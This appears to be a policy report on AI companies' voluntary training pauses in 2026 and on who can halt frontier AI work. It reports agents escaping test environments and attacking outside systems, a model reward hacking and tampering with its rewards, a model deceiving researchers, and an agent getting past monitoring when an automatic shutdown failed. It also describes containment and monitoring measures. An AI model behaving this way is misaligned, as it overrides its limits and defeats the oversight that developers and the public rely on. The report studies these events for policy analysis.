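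GovAI worries that other companies will respond to version 3.0 by weakening their own policies. Competitor clauses make that easier. OpenAI can cite a rival's inadequate safeguards as a reason to relax its own, and Anthropic need not pause if OpenAI is close behind without a convincing safety case. Each company could then justify continuing by pointing to the other. The same clauses could raise standards, because Anthropic must match its rivals if all of them can show that their models are safe. But that requires strong evidence about every serious competitor, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

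## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work more than once in 2026, usually for days or weeks. Only one of these halts, OpenAI's restriction of work on its Astra model in August, clearly followed from a published pause pledge. The companies made the other halts on their own initiative, mostly after models in testing or training had acted without authorisation. Neither company stopped all development or withdrew its existing models from sale, and both released stronger models within months.

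### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had left a test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models in testing had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident involving Claude on 4 August.

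OpenAI responded by stopping research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI disclosed it only on 18 August, after it had ended.

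During the pause, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems, red-teamed them (attacked them to find weaknesses) and extended its monitoring. It already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. But chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the model and hadn't used these tools in the July test, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Staff had taken about a week to notice the attack.

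Under the new system, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI investigators, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. This small stopping rule sensibly defaults to a halt when staff are uncertain, which is the opposite of the default in Anthropic's appendix on competitors.

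Some work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI did not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved.

### Astra: restricted in August, on sale in September

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Work that met them continued. On 18 August a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to new, more secure systems first.

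OpenAI said its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In one respect it did more than it had promised, because it acted before the tests were conclusive. But it interpreted the promised halt narrowly. The framework called for stopping development until OpenAI had *specified* adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. Once OpenAI had written down the new requirements, it could argue that any Astra work meeting them could continue.

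OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restriction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and the most capable it had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days.

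OpenAI controlled both the halt and the restart. Its leaders can accept or reject the internal advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The leaders who had to decide whether Astra was safe enough were also responsible for the company's revenue.

### Anthropic's less visible halts

Anthropic also paused some work after the July incidents, but disclosed this only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its higher-risk environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

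Anthropic used the time to build a detector for models trying to escape their environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an updated detector was ready.

In mid-August, by contrast, Anthropic was publicly arguing that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate reason to pause as long as it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). But its own pause on some training lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it had probably begun by the time Anthropic was making that argument. The argument and the pause are compatible, because the pause addressed insecure environments rather than the models' capabilities. Still, anyone following the public debate in August would have thought that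 only OpenAI had stopped anything.

Anthropic also disclosed two earlier interventions in its August statement. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly (reward hacking). The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and was adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

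The second intervention was larger. By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are thinking. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. The freeze lasted longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses but didn't make the news at the time, so a list of pauses compiled from news reports would have missed it.

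Anthropic has some evidence that the freeze was worthwhile. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments taken from its real training. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several publicly released Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

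The experiment shows that flawed tasks can make a model dangerous, but not how much danger the April freeze removed, because the experimental model was trained on a far more concentrated set of flawed tasks than any model meant for customers. The new checks were also imperfect. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left bad tasks in use for longer.

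### OpenAI pauses again

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause would last until OpenAI had done more red-teaming and confirmed that the gap was closed.

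The incident was less serious than the July attack on Hugging Face, which had gone on for about a week before anyone noticed. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. But an automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The August changes had therefore made detection much faster without making containment reliable. Kahn judges them insufficient, which is fair, because better containment was one of the main purposes of the first pause. BOAC made a similar mistake when it put the Comet back into service after many modifications that didn't include the necessary one.

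OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less time. OpenAI permanently abandoned the original run and planned to start a new one with more measures to discourage such behaviour.

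### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. It had also tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

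The Associated Press calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation. Both descriptions have some basis, because OpenAI abandoned an October launch of this version but kept developing the Astra series. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when an announcement about safety would have been useful publicity. But OpenAI may not have chosen the date, because the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. OpenAI also told the public that its new model had behaved badly, which was unlikely to impress the president or paying customers.

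### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next model by about six weeks, until at least January. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. That is unusual, because most of the other halts in 2026 and most of the historical cases came after something had gone wrong.

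Anthropic says it needs the time for safety and security work, but its only condition for restarting is a date, which is weaker than the condition OpenAI set in September. Anthropic may extend the delay, so its actions in January will be better evidence of how firm the condition is than the announcement was.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

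The effect of the wait depends on how quickly one generation of models leads to the next. Suppose each generation takes *L* days of work, and no progress happens during the wait. The full cycle then takes *L* + 14 days, and the number of generations per year falls by the fraction

**14 / (L + 14)**

If a generation takes 90 days, the wait slows Anthropic by about 13%. If AI speeds up research until a generation takes 14 days, the wait slows it by 50%. However fast the research became, Anthropic could complete no more than about 26 generations a year. The wait therefore works as a speed limit should, because it slows Anthropic only a little now and would slow it most when progress was fastest.

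In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the two weeks. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### Which halts did the companies have to make?

| Halt | Did a published pledge require it? | What continued | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, July–August | Probably not | ChatGPT and some research | Better isolation, red-teaming and monitoring |
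| OpenAI's restriction of Astra work, from 7 August | Yes | Astra work that met the new requirements | Each job meets the requirements |
| Anthropic's training pause, August | Probably not | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Automatic detection, with human review for some tasks |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | Arguably | ChatGPT and developers' access to its models | A closed gap and more red-teaming |
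| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Probably not | Sales of earlier models | An internal safety standard |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay, 30 November | Probably not | Sales and use of existing models | January at the earliest |

The two-week pause was separate from the Astra restriction, though OpenAI discussed both in the same statement. If Kahn's dates are right, the pause began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August, so the Critical threshold can't have triggered it. Altman said no single event had decided the matter, and Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond the framework, as 杨 reported.

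The September pause is harder to classify. By then OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so a known gap in its safeguards may have obliged the company to stop. OpenAI gave a slightly different reason. It said that its safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Stopping when such an assumption fails is a good rule, but OpenAI had not yet written it into its framework.

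In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Its narrower promise about competitors probably didn't require the November delay, so the delay was most likely voluntary.

The companies thus stopped more often than their pledges required. This is a good sign of their willingness to pause, but it also shows a gap in the pledges. Frontier safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, whereas most of the 2026 halts came after a company had failed to control a model's behaviour or had found that its training or test environments were insecure. A company that followed only its published thresholds could have continued through most of these events.

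### Could outsiders check?

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but training happens on the company's own computers, so for most of 2026 they had little evidence of a halt beyond the company's word. OpenAI and Anthropic did begin to disclose halts sooner. They revealed their summer pauses when these were over or nearly over, OpenAI announced the September pause while it was under way, and Anthropic announced its November delay in advance.

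Early disclosure doesn't prove that work has stopped. When OpenAI announced its first pause, some people online asked what evidence would show them that the security work was complete (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Others suspected the pause was marketing, or thought "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

The theory that the pause was an excuse fits Astra poorly, since OpenAI released it within a month and it was stronger than anything the company had released before. The theory is harder to rule out for the large training run that OpenAI kept on hold, because outsiders couldn't tell whether that run also had technical problems.

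Independent groups investigated some of the incidents. Mills and Sabin report that two testing organisations published analyses of OpenAI's July attack, and that Anthropic planned a review with METR. Transluce, another research organisation, found evidence in September that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange. Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has escaped, because the escape leaves traces on other people's systems, but they need access to the company itself to confirm that it has stopped training. Embedded evaluators began to get that access only in the autumn.

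### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. It also said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The clearest commercial cost is Astra's late release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed it by "a certain number of weeks". The effect on revenue can be estimated roughly from figures in 刘's report. OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, a rise of $1 billion in 13 weeks. If a three-week delay put that growth three weeks behind, OpenAI would lose

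**3/13 × $1 billion ≈ $230 million**

in each quarter that it stayed behind. That is about 3% of its quarterly revenue, and small beside its operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. Boeing's grounding of the MAX cost it about $1 billion a month.

This estimate leaves out customers who moved to a rival in the meantime, but few seem to have left because OpenAI was a few weeks late. Demand for Astra was so strong in September that OpenAI, short of computing power, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

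Altman expected the August pause to affect later models more than the next release, so some of its effect may not have appeared yet. The models released by mid-November show little sign of being held back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI rated it and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal. Either model might have come out sooner without the pauses, but neither company had obviously fallen behind the other.

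One reason may be that both companies paused in August, which would have made delay less damaging to each. Any such benefit was accidental, because Anthropic didn't disclose its pause until the end of the month, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on it.

During its security push in the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and it went ahead with its stock market listing in November, so investors evidently didn't regard the summer's incidents and pauses as fatal. The listing isn't evidence of how they viewed the pre-training delay, which Anthropic announced only on 30 November.

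That delay may also have done Anthropic relatively little commercial harm. It came three weeks after the company had released a new flagship model, and a model that starts pre-training in January would take months to reach customers anyway. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and Lotz notes that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

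Anthropic's first delay may have been its most expensive. The company says it held back the original Claude model for about six months, much longer than any of the 2026 pauses. It had a working version in 2022 but used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, four months before Claude reached the public. Outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of why it waited.

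The delay helped give OpenAI a large head start with consumers, yet by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion, well above OpenAI's. A company can evidently recover from a six-month delay. But Anthropic is a single case, and few people would remember a company that had waited and failed.

### Are voluntary pauses enough?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause as a possible guide for the future. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that pacing doesn't require a fixed delay. There is a good argument for that flexibility, because no published threshold had anticipated everything that went wrong in 2026, and a company that could pause only under a rule written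 in advance might have carried on.

Critics want rules that let outsiders both predict when a company will stop and check whether it has stopped. Axios points out that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time, and that market pressure will influence how long it waits. In the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI said the model had missed a high standard, but the standard is internal and OpenAI applies it itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would treat the next model the same way.

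Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In the statement disclosing its August pause, it called for something firmer, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Similarly, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, which would be firmer than what OpenAI had just done.

The critics have the stronger case on when to restart. A company can often recognise an emergency and stop without a detailed rule, as OpenAI did twice. Deciding how long to pause is harder, because the drawbacks of each extra week are obvious, while the remaining faults are ones nobody has found. OpenAI made that decision alone in August, and another agent got past its new safeguards about a month after it described them.

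## Who inside a company can stop its main programme?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to pause in 2026, but the people inside each company have different powers and interests. Safety staff can usually only advise. The chief executive normally decides, and is also responsible for the company's revenue. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but its decision may not last. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff and investors got him reinstated within five days.

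### The power to advise, to delay and to stop

Someone with the power to advise can recommend a halt, but work continues unless somebody else agrees. Someone with the power to delay must approve a step before it happens, so they can hold it up by refusing to sign. Someone with the power to stop can order work to end even if everyone else wants to continue.

Advice can strongly influence a company if ignoring it would hurt the company, as it would when a drug company's data monitoring committee recommends stopping a trial. An AI company that overrules its safety staff faces no comparable penalty, and outsiders may never hear about it.

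Boards have more power than managers but often less information. Directors meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise, so they may not hear about a danger in time to act. American courts have responded by making directors responsible for trying to learn about such dangers.

### What did Blue Bell's board lack?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware companies. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. Shareholders can enforce this duty through a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf, with any money they win going to the company. These suits, known as "Caremark claims" after a 1996 ruling, rarely succeed.

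The leading recent case began in 2015 with an outbreak of the bacterium listeria at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died. Delaware's chief justice, Leo Strine (2019), recounts in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* that Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The shutdown left the company so short of cash that it had to accept a new investment, which diluted existing shareholders' stakes, and one shareholder sued.

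A lower court dismissed the suit. In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, according to Atkins and Lockwood (2019), in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The case had not gone to trial, so the court took the shareholder's detailed allegations as true. The full opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, lists what was missing before the outbreak:

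- The board had no committee responsible for food safety.
- It had no schedule for discussing the subject, and its minutes showed no sign of regular discussion.
- It had no process that required managers to report on food safety.
- Managers gave the board some favourable information, but the minutes showed no sign that they had passed on the warnings they received before the deaths.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and had regular visits from government inspectors. The court said this showed only that managers were following ordinary regulations. Managers had also briefed the board on "operational issues", but the court said this probably happens at every company's board meetings.

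The court called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors would struggle to argue that model safety was a side issue.

The standard is still low. The court said it was judging only whether the board had tried to set up a monitoring system, not how well the system had worked. It cited an earlier case in which General Motors' directors escaped liability even though the company's actions had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders complained that it should have had a better one.

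### The case against Boeing's directors

In September 2021 a Delaware court applied the same test to Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the shareholders' claims to proceed on two grounds. Before the first crash, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the board neither discussed safety regularly nor required managers to report on it. After the first crash, the directors had a clear warning but treated it mainly as a publicity and legal risk, and they put off their own investigation.

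In 2019 Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, told newspapers that the board had considered grounding the MAX after the first crash. According to the ruling, which again took the shareholders' allegations as true, the board had not. Zurn treated such statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, and Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that the directors' insurers would pay the money to Boeing. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by a law firm that represented the shareholders, lists several changes that Boeing agreed to make:

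- add a director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with such expertise
- write into its bylaws that one person can't be both chief executive and chair of the board
- require its chief safety officer to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created after the second crash

Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* says these would include complaints from the engineers who work at Boeing on the FAA's behalf.

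Lieff Cabraser describes the payment as the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. But it was only about 1.2% of the $20 billion that the grounding directly cost Boeing, and insurance covered it, so the financial threat to individual directors was small. The new structure may have prevented some failures, which nobody can count, but it did not prevent the factory error that caused a panel to blow off a MAX in January 2024, less than two years after the judge approved the settlement.

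### Why this duty doesn't tell a board to halt

A board can meet its duty of oversight without stopping a programme. Delaware law protects directors from claims of poor oversight if they set up a reasonable reporting system and monitor it in good faith, as *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains. Suppose an AI company's board hears every month that a new model might help people attack power grids, discusses the evidence carefully and votes to continue. A court would probably treat the vote as a business judgement, even if the decision turned out badly.

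Courts have good reason for this restraint. Warnings look much clearer after an accident than before, and a judge is poorly placed to decide which of many uncertain dangers justified closing a factory. The same restraint protects a board that votes to pause, because shareholders who thought the pause too expensive would find it very hard to win a lawsuit over it.

The law is stricter with directors who knowingly let their company act illegally, so their duty of oversight would have more force if a statute required a halt. Otherwise, the duty helps mainly by making directors more likely to hear about a danger while they can still act. If Boeing's board had had a safety committee in 2018, somebody would at least have had to decide whether to discuss grounding the MAX.

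A derivative suit is also a poor way to protect people outside the company, because it comes after the harm and compensates the company for its own losses. An AI accident could hurt many people but cost the developer relatively little, leaving shareholders little to recover.

The duty also depends on where a company is incorporated. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' duties.

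### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic already have much of the monitoring that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, so the duty of oversight probably requires little more of them. The table shows who does what under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's April 2026 policy and the companies' ownership arrangements.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
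| Deciding whether to proceed | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overseeing the decision | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Choosing the company's directors | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The framework says the group can't "filibuster", because the company's leaders may decide without it. Those leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who recommended halting a major training run could stay on only if reappointed by the people whose plans the halt would disrupt. The framework also tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which makes it less likely to recommend a complete halt.

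The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. The framework already allowed the board to reverse a decision by OpenAI's leaders. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set several conditions for not opposing the change.

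Under those conditions, OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

The conditions explicitly give people outside the company's management real power to halt a release, but are less clear about whether the committee could halt training. The foundation was also not very separate from the company, because every member of its board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect.

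At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions jointly with the chief executive. On paper, the officer can delay a model by refusing to approve it, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do. But the officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't cover disagreements between the two. The officer also interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the post in 2024. He publicly defended dropping the company's general promise to pause, so he seems unlikely to use the post to stop Anthropic while its rivals continue.

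Anthropic's board and the trust learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it, unless the case for continuing relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted risk reports and anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The board receives a quarterly update on these complaints, and at least one director must be able to receive any complaint about the officer.

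The trust's main power is to elect directors, and Anthropic designed that power to grow until the trust could choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive, but this would be far too slow to stop a training run that had just become dangerous. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

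Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave it many more shareholders, any of whom might sue over poor oversight. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Shareholders with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors have balanced profit against its mission. Such a suit could accuse the directors of ignoring a danger or of pausing at too high a cost, but they have wide legal discretion either way.

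A falling share price may put more pressure on the directors than any lawsuit. But Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model the same month it listed, so going public has not ruled out a short pause.

### Would Google DeepMind find it easier to stop?

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earned about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising in 2024. Alphabet could halt work on its most capable models and remain a very large business, much as General Motors could close Cruise and keep selling cars. If OpenAI or Anthropic did the same, it would give up growth in almost everything it sells.

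The comparison with GM is limited because Alphabet uses its AI models in its search engine and sells access to them through its cloud business. Falling behind in AI could therefore damage the advertising revenue that makes a halt affordable. Alphabet could survive a long pause more easily than Anthropic, but it may be no more willing to order one.

DeepMind's leaders have limited power to stop its main programme. After Google bought the company in 2014, they spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of its shareholder votes, so together they could replace the board. They would therefore probably decide whether a halt lasted.

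### Did the board's authority hold in November 2023?

In 2023, OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal power. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no seats on it. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

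Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire him to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

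A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Sam Altman. The directors still lost, because they could not run OpenAI without its staff, who had jobs available elsewhere. Microsoft had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

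The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could halt a training run. WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety had some bearing on that loss of trust. The directors gave staff very little explanation at the time. A board that suspended one project, published alarming test results and kept the chief executive would be asking employees to accept much less than this board did.

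The board also kept some bargaining power. Altman agreed to an internal investigation and returned without a board seat, which he regained after the WilmerHale review. Still, the episode is good evidence that a board can't sustain a decision if nearly all the staff reject it and a rival is ready to hire them. The 2025 conditions protect the foundation's authority over the company's directors, but they can't stop employees from leaving. The threat to leave would be weaker if rivals had halted the same work.

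### Staff ask for a way to slow down

In 2026 AI company employees pushed their industry in the opposite direction. After that summer's incidents with escaped agents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

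Mowshowitz emphasises in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter called for the ability to slow development later. It did not ask anyone to stop work immediately. He also collects statements showing how much the signatories' views differed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%. The policy writer Dean Ball, who also signed, is far more optimistic. He wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

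Supporters such as the economist Samuel Hammond argue that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all slow down but none wants to do so alone, and that a shared mechanism would solve this problem. Opponents don't want AI to slow down, and some worry about giving any group the power to decide how fast it advances. Mowshowitz accepts that the worry is reasonable, but replies that a lack of coordination among AI companies would not preserve a free society if their models came to outperform people at almost everything.

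Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in August. They may be right, but the companies had strong reasons to pause anyway, because the incidents that prompted the letter had also exposed faults in their security.

The letter was also a much weaker form of pressure than the one in 2023. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the earlier letter and threatened to leave within days. The 1,100 signatories in 2026 were a small minority of the four companies' employees, they addressed the government, and several of them ran the companies concerned, so their letter doesn't show what happens when staff want to stop and management doesn't. That conflict did arise at Google in 2018, when employees helped to end a military contract, but the contract was tiny.

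The letter could still make it easier for a board to sustain a future halt, because many researchers and some executives have publicly accepted that slowing down might become necessary. But they endorsed slowing the whole industry, and might object if their own company stopped alone.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that people and companies shouldn't wait for the rest of the industry to stop. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he said it was not rational for anyone to be advancing capabilities at a leading AI company, and that each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving's argument relies on researchers' power to refuse to do the work, which neither company's safety policy gives to anyone. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how effective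 a threat to leave can be, but they used it to bring back a chief executive.

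## Can laws, outside evaluators or agreements between rivals make a pause binding?

A company that pauses alone can lose staff and customers to its rivals, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. An outside body could solve both problems if it could order every developer to stop and penalise those that refused. Few existing arrangements work that way. The new American AI laws make companies publish safety policies but don't allow any official to halt a model, the European Union can restrict sales, and outside evaluators can only report what they find. The results of self-policing in older industries suggest which of these arrangements is likely to change what companies do.

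### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers feared strict new laws, and by 1989 their trade association had launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Every member had to adopt the codes, but members reported their own progress without any outside check, and the association was not known to have expelled anyone for failing to follow them.

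Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic releases to compare members' plants with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, and members cleaned up no faster than non-members and may have been slower. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

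Later research was more mixed. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants, but cut their accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme can help companies do what already benefits them, but is a poor way to make them give up revenue for other people's safety.

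American nuclear operators created a stronger system in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends a team to inspect every American nuclear plant about every two years and grades it. The grades aren't public, but chief executives learn one another's at an annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can also shut a reactor down.

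In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO largely a success. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It's hard to say how much of the drop was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period.

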